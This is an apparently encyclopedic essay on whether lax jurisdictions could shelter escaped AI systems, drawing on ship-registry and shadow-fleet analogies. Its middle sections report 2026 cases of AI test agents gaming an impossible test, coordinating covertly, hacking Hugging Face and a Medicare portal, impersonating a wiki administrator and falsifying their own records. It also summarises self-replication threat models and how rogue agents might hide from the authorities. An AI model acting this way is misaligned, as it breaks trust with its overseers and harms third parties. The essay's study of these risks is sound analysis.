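# Permissive jurisdictions as havens for escaped or uncontrolled AI systems

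## What a haven is, and what an escaped AI system would need from one

A haven is a jurisdiction whose laws, or failure to enforce them, let an actor avoid rules that other states apply. Shipowners use havens to escape safety and labour rules, and wealthy people use them to shield money from tax. Writers on AI policy have recently asked whether havens could also shelter an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, or a stolen copy of one. A thief would take the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

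Nobody has documented an AI system continuing to run in a haven. In 2026, AI agents (models set up to take actions over many steps, such as running code or buying services) broke out of their test environments. Full escape means that a system runs on hardware its developer does not control and can keep itself running there. In October 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still listed full escape as a hypothetical case, though perhaps a nearby one. Any claim about havens for such systems is therefore inference, mostly by analogy with ships, money and data.

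### Where a state's power stops

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and events. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, divides it into the authority to make rules, to decide cases and to compel obedience. Havens exist because a state can often make rules for conduct abroad but can normally enforce them only at home.

In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that, unless a treaty or custom permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". This is the classic statement of the prohibition, which Kamminga treats as uncontroversial. The case arose after a French and a Turkish vessel collided on the high seas and Turkish nationals died. Turkey put a French national on trial, which the court allowed on its president's casting vote.

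A state needs only a sufficient connection to conduct abroad to make rules about it. The offender or the victim may be its national, or the conduct may threaten its security. In commercial law, substantial effects at home can be enough, a principle an American court already called settled law in 1945. AI laws can reach abroad in the same way. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that California's AI laws apply based on where the users are, not where the company is registered. The EU's AI Act can cover a provider anywhere in the world if its system affects the EU market, as *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) discusses in its study of how firms might avoid the Act.

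Foreign firms mostly obey such rules because they want the customers. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, describes how the EU made compliance with its data-protection law a condition of entering its market, and so in effect set a world standard. This pressure is strong, but it works only on those with something to sell.

Enforcement includes arresting a fugitive, seizing evidence or inspecting a building. States sometimes break the rule against doing this abroad. Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, which drew a UN Security Council resolution, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court allowed the trial of a defendant whom the United States had forcibly taken from Mexico. Western states increasingly order internet companies to hand over data that the companies control but store on foreign servers. Ryngaert considers the legality of these orders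 unsettled, but thinks that police who hack into computers abroad for evidence probably break the rule. Switching off a foreign computer would be more intrusive than copying files from it.

Jurisdiction can depend on nationality as well as location. A state has authority over its own companies and aircraft wherever they operate, and over any vessel on its register that flies its flag, as the US ocean agency NOAA sets out. Owners can therefore choose a nationality that suits them. Model weights have no nationality, so a government that wants to stop a model has to act through a machine, company or person that has a location or nationality.

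Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity where the rules suit the actor best, and people who are good at it use many places at once. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) gives an example. A trust in Liechtenstein owns a shell company in Jersey, which controls smaller shell companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a flat in Miami and a yacht in Sardinia with Panamanian title. The beneficial owner, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls the assets, whatever names are on the papers, is a Russian oligarch. Investigators follow such chains because they expect to find a person at the end.

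### Four kinds of host

Governments end up hosting what others forbid for different reasons, and the reason matters to anyone trying to change their minds.

Some havens sell leniency. Panama and Liberia register a vastly disproportionate share of the world's large ships. Nussbaum attributes this to lighter rules on safety, tax and working conditions, from which the two countries profit handsomely. In the United States, Delaware does the same for companies, South Dakota for trusts and Wyoming for personal taxes. Because these jurisdictions earn money from leniency, outsiders can bargain with them or threaten that income.

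Other governments are merely indifferent, because the harm falls on foreigners. Ryngaert gives the example of an export cartel, which the exporting country may tolerate as long as it adds to national income, while the importing countries pay the higher prices. An AI system that defrauded only people abroad while paying for its electricity locally would put its host country in much the same position.

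Other states would act but lack the means. Around 2008, Somalia's transitional government could not police the coast that pirates were working from, and the UN Security Council let foreign navies into Somali waters with the government's consent. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, explains that international law requires states to take care that activities under their control do not harm other countries, but that the care required depends partly on what the state is able to do. A poor country that tried its best to stop an escaped AI system and warned those at risk might therefore have fully met its legal duty even if the system kept running.

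A strong state may also protect an actor for its own ends. AI offers only a partial example so far. Just Security reports that in November 2025 Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets and automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. In this case a state backed human hackers rather than sheltering a stray system, and the hackers depended on a service that Anthropic ran and could cut off. A state with its own copy of the weights would not depend on such a service, and if it was powerful, outsiders would have little to threaten it with.

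In practice the motives mix. A government that does not care can always plead that it lacks the means.

### Firms, thieves and agents that nobody directs

People often conflate three situations when they talk about AI "going offshore": a firm chooses a lenient country, thieves run stolen weights, or an agent runs with no human directing it. These situations differ in whom a court could order to stop.

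Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, argues that AI will go offshore as finance did. Both move almost instantly and involve assets that are hard to find or seize across borders, and investigating either requires cooperation between countries whose rules differ. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to sell election disinformation in a neighbouring country. Its holding company is in Bermuda, it licenses its algorithm from Ireland, its training data comes from somewhere with weak privacy law, its data centre is in Brazil and its profits go to Guernsey. Nussbaum's proposed remedies also come from the fight against money laundering: large technology companies policing their customers as banks do, international task forces, journalists and whistleblowers. Nussbaum acknowledges that they may not work very well.

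As part of the case, Nussbaum reasons that if shipowners can evade regulation even though ships are enormous and easy to track, something digital should be even harder to control. This is only half convincing. Model weights are easy to move, but they do nothing until somebody loads them onto chips in a data centre, which cannot be moved when an inspector arrives.

Nussbaum's actors are all companies. They have directors, bank accounts, lawyers and reputations, and usually some of these are within reach of a working court. A home state can regulate what its own companies do overseas, and Ryngaert adds that some states, mostly in financial law, claim authority over artificial arrangements meant to dodge their rules. The law still has gaps, but there is somebody to sue. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes one such gap, in which a firm could process copyrighted works outside the EU, exploit doubt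 about how far EU copyright law reaches, and still end up with a model that affects the EU market.

An order to shut down a stolen AI model means little to the thieves running it until the police can arrest them. US lawmakers responded to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with a bill that Semafor describes as requiring companies to be able to shut down their models at short notice. A developer can do this for the copies it runs, but not for a copy on somebody else's server. The useful order would go to the company that rents the thieves their machines, and whether that company obeys depends on where it is.

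When nobody directs an agent, the authorities do not have even a thief to pursue. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) separates loss of control from misuse and ordinary system failure because misuse and failure both leave an owner whom the authorities can order to act. *Sovereign Agents* (2026), a paper on decentralised AI, describes how responsibility for such agents is spread across designers, infrastructure providers, the people who govern the underlying protocols and the people who trade with the agents. A court could still order a cloud company or data-centre operator to take a machine offline, but there would be nobody it could order to call the agent off. Chesterman proposed in 2021 that all states require the conduct of AI systems to be traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one country, a rule that a fully escaped agent would breach just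 by running.

The idea of an AI system supporting itself comes from separate thinking about security inside AI companies. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described it in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. Leike doubted that such a model could keep up with the best AI, since that would take a great many chips and world-class research skill. He thought it more likely that the model would find an economic niche, perhaps a criminal one, and pay its own cloud bills. Other criminals might then steal it. Leike expected that this could cause a lot of harm, though not necessarily a catastrophe.

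*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 preprint from the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, describes the same kind of agent in more detail. The agent earns money online, pays its running costs, and uses the cloud to launch more copies of itself, which repeat the cycle. The paper's diagram shows an agent that designs posters, taking in $5 against costs of 75 cents, but these figures are illustrative rather than measured. The newsletter essay *On the loose* points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face neither copied their weights nor tried to obtain replacement hardware, though it expects agents that pay their own way sooner or later.

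### What it would have to find there

The AI model Leike describes needs very little from a haven in the legal sense. It needs a cloud company that takes its payments without asking questions. An escaped system would also need other things, and governments can control some of its requirements much more than others.

| Need | Who can withhold it | Why that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, before a copy gets out | Afterwards nobody can be sure of finding every copy |
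| Compute (specialised chips and data centres) | The data-centre operator or cloud company; the host government, by order or seizure | The operator may be unwilling or out of reach |
| Electricity | The utility, the grid operator, the host government | Data centres have backup power |
| Money | Banks and payment companies, and the governments that regulate them | The agent may steal, or avoid banks |
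| Network access | Internet carriers and exchanges, the data-centre operator | One missed connection is enough |
| Legal identity, sometimes | Company registries, and providers that check their customers | A false name or a human front may do |

Identity is on the list because renting a server or opening an account often requires the customer to give a name. An agent running on hijacked machines could operate without a name or money.

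Electricity looks like the surest of these. Colgan and colleagues examined it closely for the United States and concluded that if an AI system escaped tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power fast enough. Officials would first have to find the machines. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those used for training. Backup power could also keep the machines running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Cutting the power would not stop an agent that could set itself up elsewhere before officials could issue an order.

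Those findings come from a rich country with functioning courts and strong reasons to act. The paper does not cover international coordination, but it lists an agent reaching compute outside US jurisdiction as one way a power cut might fail. Abroad, American officials would face the same practical problems and would also need another government's agreement.

Money is the easiest item in the table for outside governments to reach. Ryngaert cites cases in which US courts claimed authority over foreign dealings merely because the dollars had passed through a New York bank account. Ryngaert finds such thin connections problematic, but few governments have protested. So a state can sometimes block payments to a server abroad without acting inside the host country. It also has some control over internet traffic that uses its own cables and carriers. The machines and their power supply are in the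 host country. If that country's government is willing and able, it can withhold everything in the table except weights that have already leaked.

An escaped system would therefore mainly need its host to do nothing. Shipowners and tax evaders need someone in the haven to knowingly provide a service, such as a certificate from Panama or a bank account. An escaped system could keep running on a machine that nobody switches off, in a country whose government doesn't know the system is there. If so, states that are indifferent or lack the means to act seem likelier hosts than states that sell leniency, though much more is documented about the sellers.

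## The AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Sourbut sorts the activity of uncontrolled AI systems into four types. Breaking in means getting into someone else's computer without permission, by technical means or trickery. Breaking out means leaving the closed environment in which a developer is testing or training a system. Both happened several times in 2026. The other two types, full escape and insider infiltration (a threat from within an organisation), are still hypothetical.

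An agent that leaves its test environment can damage computers in any country, but the model behind it still runs on machines that its developer or tester controls, and they can end the run. They could not do this after a full escape, because the model would be running on machines outside their control. So for each incident it matters who owned the machines, where they were and how quickly anybody noticed the breakout.

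### Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit known software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another through an internal store of software packages that they all shared.

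*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI going through the records.

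The agents, about 700 of them, had already worked out how to produce the answers when they attacked Hugging Face. They believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got each answer, and they hoped to find details of the scorer on the company's servers that would help them get around this check. OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

The models ran on systems that OpenAI controlled. The agents also ran code on a server that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal and, from 11 July, on Hugging Face's own servers. All three companies are American and within reach of American courts. Hugging Face locked the agents out of its systems on 13 July, but it could not stop the agents themselves. A large share of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators, had already ended around the start of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

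Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI revealed days later that they were its own, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI could have known much sooner. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

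### A wiki, a health portal and a British test

In May and June other OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, identifies the site as DseWiki and reports more than 18,000 messages. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reports that some agents posed as the site's administrator, using an account name with one Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic lookalike.

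The wiki's owner could delete the messages or close the site, wherever its server was, but neither step would have stopped the agents, which ran elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, about three months after it happened. Euronews (2026) reported that the company had known for weeks, while Techdirt reported that it had known for many months.

Another case involved the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public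 data. The agent left a small test file on the server, but OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had opened patient records or established continuing access.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after it was sent. Services Australia could have shut the agent out at any time if it had known the agent was there. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, investigated. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might have been affected.

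Anthropic's three cases needed less ingenuity, because the agents already had internet access. On 30 July the company reported that its model had reached the internet from a testing partner's environment and compromised three organisations. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, attributes this to a mistaken understanding of whether the environment had internet access. The place to stop the activity was the partner's test environment, wherever the three organisations were, but nobody there or at Anthropic had noticed it. Simonnet writes in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* that neither Anthropic nor Meta, which had a similar incident, detected its own incidents. The cases came to light through a review of 141,000 test runs and a warning from a testing partner.

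Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began acting against real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to support the change and persuaded one of the project's real maintainers to approve it. It also sent messages and files directly to strangers.

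In this case the British government was in effect the agents' host. It had the will and the technical skill to stop them, but they still reached people outside the test. It did notice quickly, because the agent's use of an anonymity network set off the institute's own security alert. The blog post *Look at Them, Dancing* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which learned of their agents' attacks only after Hugging Face published its account.

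### Which governments responded

California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco, where the company is based. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the case. Bonta alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants the court to order an end to both. It also seeks any profits from the practices and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

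OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if that is true, it is a weak defence against the charge that OpenAI told the public too little. The court has not yet ruled. If California wins, it can enforce the judgment because OpenAI is located in the state.

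Australia, the victim of the breach, was in a weaker position. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the breach and promised "legal consequences", according to Siew's *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* (2026). In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. The recommendations include options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm and mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and the government is to consider the reporting requirement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

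Australian police cannot enter an American data centre to read OpenAI's logs, and the government first learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI chose to send. The government does have some commercial leverage over the company. AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force, as one would expect from a company that wants to keep doing business there.

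Other authorities have done less, at least in public. Alabama opened an investigation in August, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), and the entry on the German wiki mentions an EU investigation. Both sources are AI-generated summaries, so they are weak evidence. The EU may also have less legal power here than its reputation suggests. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing done before a product reaches the market.

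In the 1860s, English courts held a mill owner liable when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, because he had kept something "likely to do mischief if it escapes". *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) applies this precedent to the Hugging Face attack and concludes that a modern court would more likely treat the attack as ordinary negligence. OpenAI might then argue that it could not have foreseen the first escape, but that defence would weaken with each new incident. California has already called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

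The blog post assumes for simplicity that both companies are English, so it does not address cross-border cases. Even if a victim could sue a foreign developer for letting a system escape, winning damages would not shut the system down.

### How close full escape is

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, written by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes and published by METR in 2024, describes how an escape could grow into a lasting problem. In its scenario, a model's weights get out through theft, open release or the model copying itself. Agents running on those weights then earn money. If they captured 5 percent of the market in business email fraud, they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They spend the money on chips to run more copies, bought through shell companies or as ordinary gaming hardware. To avoid being shut down, they spread across many small, hidden clusters of machines.

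The three talked to experts about that last stage and concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their clusters from the authorities. They found no decisive barrier at any other stage. METR nevertheless lowered the scenario's priority in favour of dangers it considered more pressing, such as AI systems that speed up AI research. The paper argued about what capable agents could do, and no agent at the time could do most of it.

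The next year, in *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues broke the problem into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying weights out, setting up copies on new machines and keeping them running. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The scores count a task as a success if the model completed it at least once in ten attempts.

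The models could rent cloud machines, write self-spreading programs and copy weights out past simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies run on new customers, and to keep a group of agents running for long. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge. Their results are now well out of date, and they had good reason to expect improvement. The failures are still informative because governments can require identity checks, and a lenient government could choose not to.

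Wiblin (2026) describes METR's next study, from May 2026, which examined whether Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's and OpenAI's own models could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run on the company's machines for purposes it has not approved. METR concluded that the models could do this on a small scale at all four companies but could not sustain it, because spreading and staying hidden requires a long series of correct decisions and the models made obvious mistakes. David Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model, estimated that the company would catch one within days, or weeks at most.

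A rogue deployment is not a full escape, because the company still owns the hardware. To escape fully, a model would need to obtain its own weights, and at Anthropic and OpenAI two people had to approve access to them. Google DeepMind was planning the same rule, and Wiblin knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model would also need an income. When testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could, it made nothing in any of four attempts.

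The summer's events make some of this look optimistic. OpenAI's agents were not especially stealthy, since they left tens of thousands of messages in one of the company's own data stores. They went on for days because nobody who could have stopped them was looking. An agent's clumsiness helps only if somebody is watching, which is worrying if the next host is a data centre whose owner never inspects what its customers run.

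The agents also did better together than METR's tests of single agents would have suggested. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This was partly because some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing so that the others could learn from the results.

Escaping a test environment and running code on other people's machines are therefore no longer the main obstacles. The later steps are still untested. An agent would have to take the model's weights, find enough chips to run them, and either pay for the chips or use them undetected for months. Even the agents with access to the hijacked server at Modal used it to reach the internet more easily, not to run the model.

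### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Several commentators object to describing any of this as AI going rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that OpenAI's system "was asked to do something, and it did it", and that it did so by cheating. An expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI* says that people designed a test that rewarded reaching the goal, relaxed the usual safeguards and then underestimated the model. On this view, the attack is evidence that the model was capable and poorly contained, but doesn't show whether it wanted to escape.

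Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, adds a political objection to the word "rogue", arguing that it helps companies avoid responsibility by shifting blame from the people who ran the tests to the software. Higgins doubts that OpenAI had even forbidden its agents to enter outside servers.

The sceptics are largely right about Anthropic's cases. The testers gave the agents a hacking exercise and a live internet connection, and the agents did the exercise. The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain this way. According to the records, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, which nobody had asked them to do, and about 7 percent succeeded to some extent, mostly in small trials. Cotra, writing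 personally in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

But the same records support the sceptics on motive. They contain nothing to suggest that the agents planned to leave OpenAI and run elsewhere. When agents gave a reason for falsifying records, they said it was to fool the automated scorer, not the humans. Agents that wreck their own runs to help others pass a test also do not seem intent on survival.

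An agent that took over a foreign server to improve a test score would be as hard for the server's owner to remove as one that did so to survive. Motive does, however, affect how likely a full escape is, because an agent whose only goal is to pass its test has no use for a haven once the test is over, unless continuing to run elsewhere would help it pass.

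## Ship registries open to any owner, and tankers under false flags

Shipping is a well-documented recent case of outsiders putting pressure on havens. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have tried to stop several hundred tankers from carrying Russian oil, partly by persuading other countries to take away the ships' flags.

### How an open registry works

On the high seas, normally only the state where a ship is registered, called its flag state, has authority over it. Many countries register only ships with some tie to them, such as a local owner. An open registry accepts owners of any nationality, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience. The owner pays a registration fee and usually an annual charge based on the ship's size. In return, the ship gets a nationality and the lighter rules that come with it.

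A country that sells its flag often has a private company run the register, sometimes from abroad. Gabon's operator, Intershipping Services, is based in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI. Flag states must also have each ship surveyed, and they commonly leave this to classification societies, private bodies that the shipowner pays. The flag state remains legally responsible for both the register and the surveys, but RUSI notes that some private registry operators have neither the mandate nor the capacity to screen ships for sanctions.

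American owners started the practice in the 1920s, when passenger ships registered in Panama could keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. Before the United States entered the Second World War, owners used Panama's flag to supply European allies through war zones that US law closed to American-flagged ships. Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Cyprus later opened their own registries. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now account for over 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity, measured by the weight ships can carry, and most of that capacity is used for ordinary trade.

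Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), in *Part VII High Seas*, lets every state set its own conditions for registering ships but requires more than a fee: "there must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship". The article does not define this link. The earlier *Convention on the High Seas* (1958) came closer to a definition, because the same sentence also required the state to effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control. UNCLOS moved that duty to Article 94, which covers safety, crews and surveys.

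Neither article sets a penalty for a missing link. A government with clear grounds to think that a flag state is neglecting a ship may report the facts to that flag state, which must then investigate. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted guidelines on registration in April 2026, but no binding international framework governs how states register ships, according to Port Technology's *IMO adopts guidelines to tackle false flag operations*.

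### From Liberia to Gabon to forged papers

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the G7 countries let Western companies insure, finance and ship Russian oil to other countries only if it sold below a set price. Russia got around the cap by assembling a shadow fleet of ageing tankers that had obscure owners and used few or no Western services. The fleet reportedly cost $14 billion. Western governments responded by sanctioning individual ships and pressing flag states to remove them from their registries.

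The big registries yielded at least partly to pressure. Panama has removed more than 650 ships since 2019, not all of them in the Russian trade, and has announced that it will stop registering tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old. Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, and Gabon quickly registered them. Cameroon, Comoros, Gambia, Sierra Leone and several other small registries also registered ships in the fleet. A ship could often get a new flag within days, and the main information-sharing agreement among registries had only 13 members.

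Some ships change registries repeatedly to stay ahead of enforcement, a practice called flag-hopping. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank that tracks Russian fuel exports, found that 134 ships changed registry within three months of being sanctioned and 85 changed at least twice within six months. Brookes Bell's *CREA Urges EU and UK to Detain Russian ‘Shadow Fleet’ Vessels* reports these figures and adds that 46 registries had flagged shadow-fleet ships since the invasion. The International Transport Workers' Federation classes only half of the 46 as flags of convenience, so much of the new business went to countries outside the traditional trade.

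The small registries then came under pressure too. Britain and the EU sanctioned Intershipping, the operator of Gabon's register, in July 2025. Cameroon removed more than 30 ships from its register, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Expands Flagged Tanker Fleet* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. *Why Are So Many Tankers Suddenly Flying African Flags*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, puts the average time before a ship's first change of flag at 45 days, down from 85.

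As real registries turned them away, many ships began to claim flags that no government had given them. Windward, a maritime data company, has identified 22 fraudulent registries. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* explains that some use the name of a state with no international ship register, such as Syria or Myanmar, while others imitate a real registry. Their operators forge certificates and build convincing websites. In 2025 somebody was promoting a registry for Matthew Island, an uninhabited Pacific island. Some ships claim a real country's flag without going through a fake registry.

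The IMO listed 470 falsely flagged ships at the end of 2025. The number rose to 529 by April 2026 and 587 by late November, according to *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026). Nearly 40 countries have complained that ships were using their flags without permission.

The Russian trade followed the opposite trend. It had 90 ships under false flags in September 2025, six times as many as the previous December, according to GTR's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil*. The number peaked at 101 in October and fell to 45 by the end of June 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *CREA*. It fell as navies began to board the ships. Iran probably accounts for much of the difference between the two trends, since Windward estimates that 62 percent of the roughly 430 tankers carrying Iranian oil are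 falsely flagged.

### What a navy may do to a ship without a flag

A warship normally may not board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas. Article 110 of the convention makes a few exceptions, including piracy, the slave trade and a reasonable suspicion that the ship has no nationality. A ship with forged papers has no nationality, so no flag state can object on its behalf. A ship that switches between two flags for convenience may also count as stateless. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship has done nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation for any loss.

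The exception covers checking the ship's papers and, if doubts remain, examining the ship. It does not by itself permit seizure, as recent EU boardings show. On 1 December 2026 Spanish naval personnel boarded the *Soufia 1*, an empty tanker with 24 crew, in the Arabian Sea. They photographed its documents, confirmed that it had no valid flag and let it sail on (gCaptain, *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*, 2026). EU forces had done much the same with the *Midag* in the Mediterranean on 13 November (The Insider, *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker*, 2026). Tracking data showed the *Midag* under the flag of Zimbabwe, which has no coast (Cook, *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker*, 2026). Evidence from such boardings can support new sanctions or action at the next port.

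Some governments have gone further and detained ships. Estonia detained the *Kiwala* in April 2025 after Djibouti, whose flag it was flying, said the ship was not on its register. Interdictions became more frequent that December. *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry* (Schuler, 2026) reports that US, French and other forces carried out nine in just over eight weeks, eight of them American operations linked to Venezuelan oil. French forces seized the *Grinch* in the Mediterranean on 22 January. Four days later, 14 European states warned shipowners that they might treat any vessel with multiple or unclear flags as stateless.

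By CREA's count, authorities boarded and detained 13 tankers in European or British coastal waters in the first half of 2026. One was the *Smyrtos*, which Royal Marines boarded in the English Channel on 14 June. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026) reports that the ship claimed Cameroon's flag and that the British authorities were still trying to prove the claim false in September. Even after a navy has the ship, the outcome can depend heavily on a registry's records.

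On 4 December, ministers meeting in Paris promised to board more ships and share intelligence more closely. gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) notes that the agreement created no new legal power to seize ships and that the United States was not among the listed supporters.

### The move to Russia's own flag

Russia had built the fleet to sail under foreign flags, which obscured the ships' connection to Moscow and spared it direct responsibility for them. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes the recent reflagging to Russia as an apparent reversal of that strategy. Reflagging also removes the best legal ground for boarding the ships, which is statelessness. On the high seas, a foreign warship would generally need Russia's consent to inspect a properly registered Russian tanker.

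CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) reports that 107 ships joined the Russian register between January 2025 and June 2026, as it grew from 280 to 382 vessels. Of the ships that joined, 87 percent were already under sanctions. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Ship Registry Grows by 36% Amid Sanctions Pressure* (2026) reports that 56 percent had sailed under a false flag at least once after being sanctioned and before gaining Russia's protection by joining its register.

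France intercepted one such tanker, the *Boracay*, off Saint-Nazaire in September 2025, and a court later sentenced its captain in absentia to a year in prison. After two months out of service, the tanker reappeared in January under the Russian flag as the *Phoenix*. Another tanker, the *Bella 1*, tried to switch to the Russian flag in the mid-Atlantic while the US Coast Guard was chasing it, and was renamed the *Marinera*. American forces boarded it anyway. The United States and Britain maintain that a new registration could not take effect during a pursuit.

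For a while, Russia seemed not to want many of these ships. Additions to its register fell from 25 in December 2025 to three in June 2026. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, published in April, judged it unlikely that Moscow would take in most of the fleet, because doing so would harm Russia's standing at the IMO and make it answerable for old ships that might cause an oil spill. CREA attributed the slowdown mainly to a draft decree that would cap the age of ships on the register.

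The trend reversed after the *Smyrtos* was seized. From July to early October, 86 shadow-fleet ships moved to the Russian flag, the fastest pace yet, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026), which cites Lloyd's List Intelligence. Falsely flagged tankers stopped loading Russian oil that summer. The timing strongly suggests that the boardings drove the change, but doesn't prove it. By September, Russian-flagged tankers carried 36 percent of the fleet's oil, more than those under any other flag, and Russian warships had begun to escort some tankers (FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026)).

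The campaign against false flags stopped Russian cargoes from travelling under them, but it had little effect on the trade itself. Russia exported about 3.7 million barrels of crude a day in September, about the same as in August, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026). Western governments also lost some leverage, because a ship under Russia's flag has even less reason to buy Western insurance or finance.

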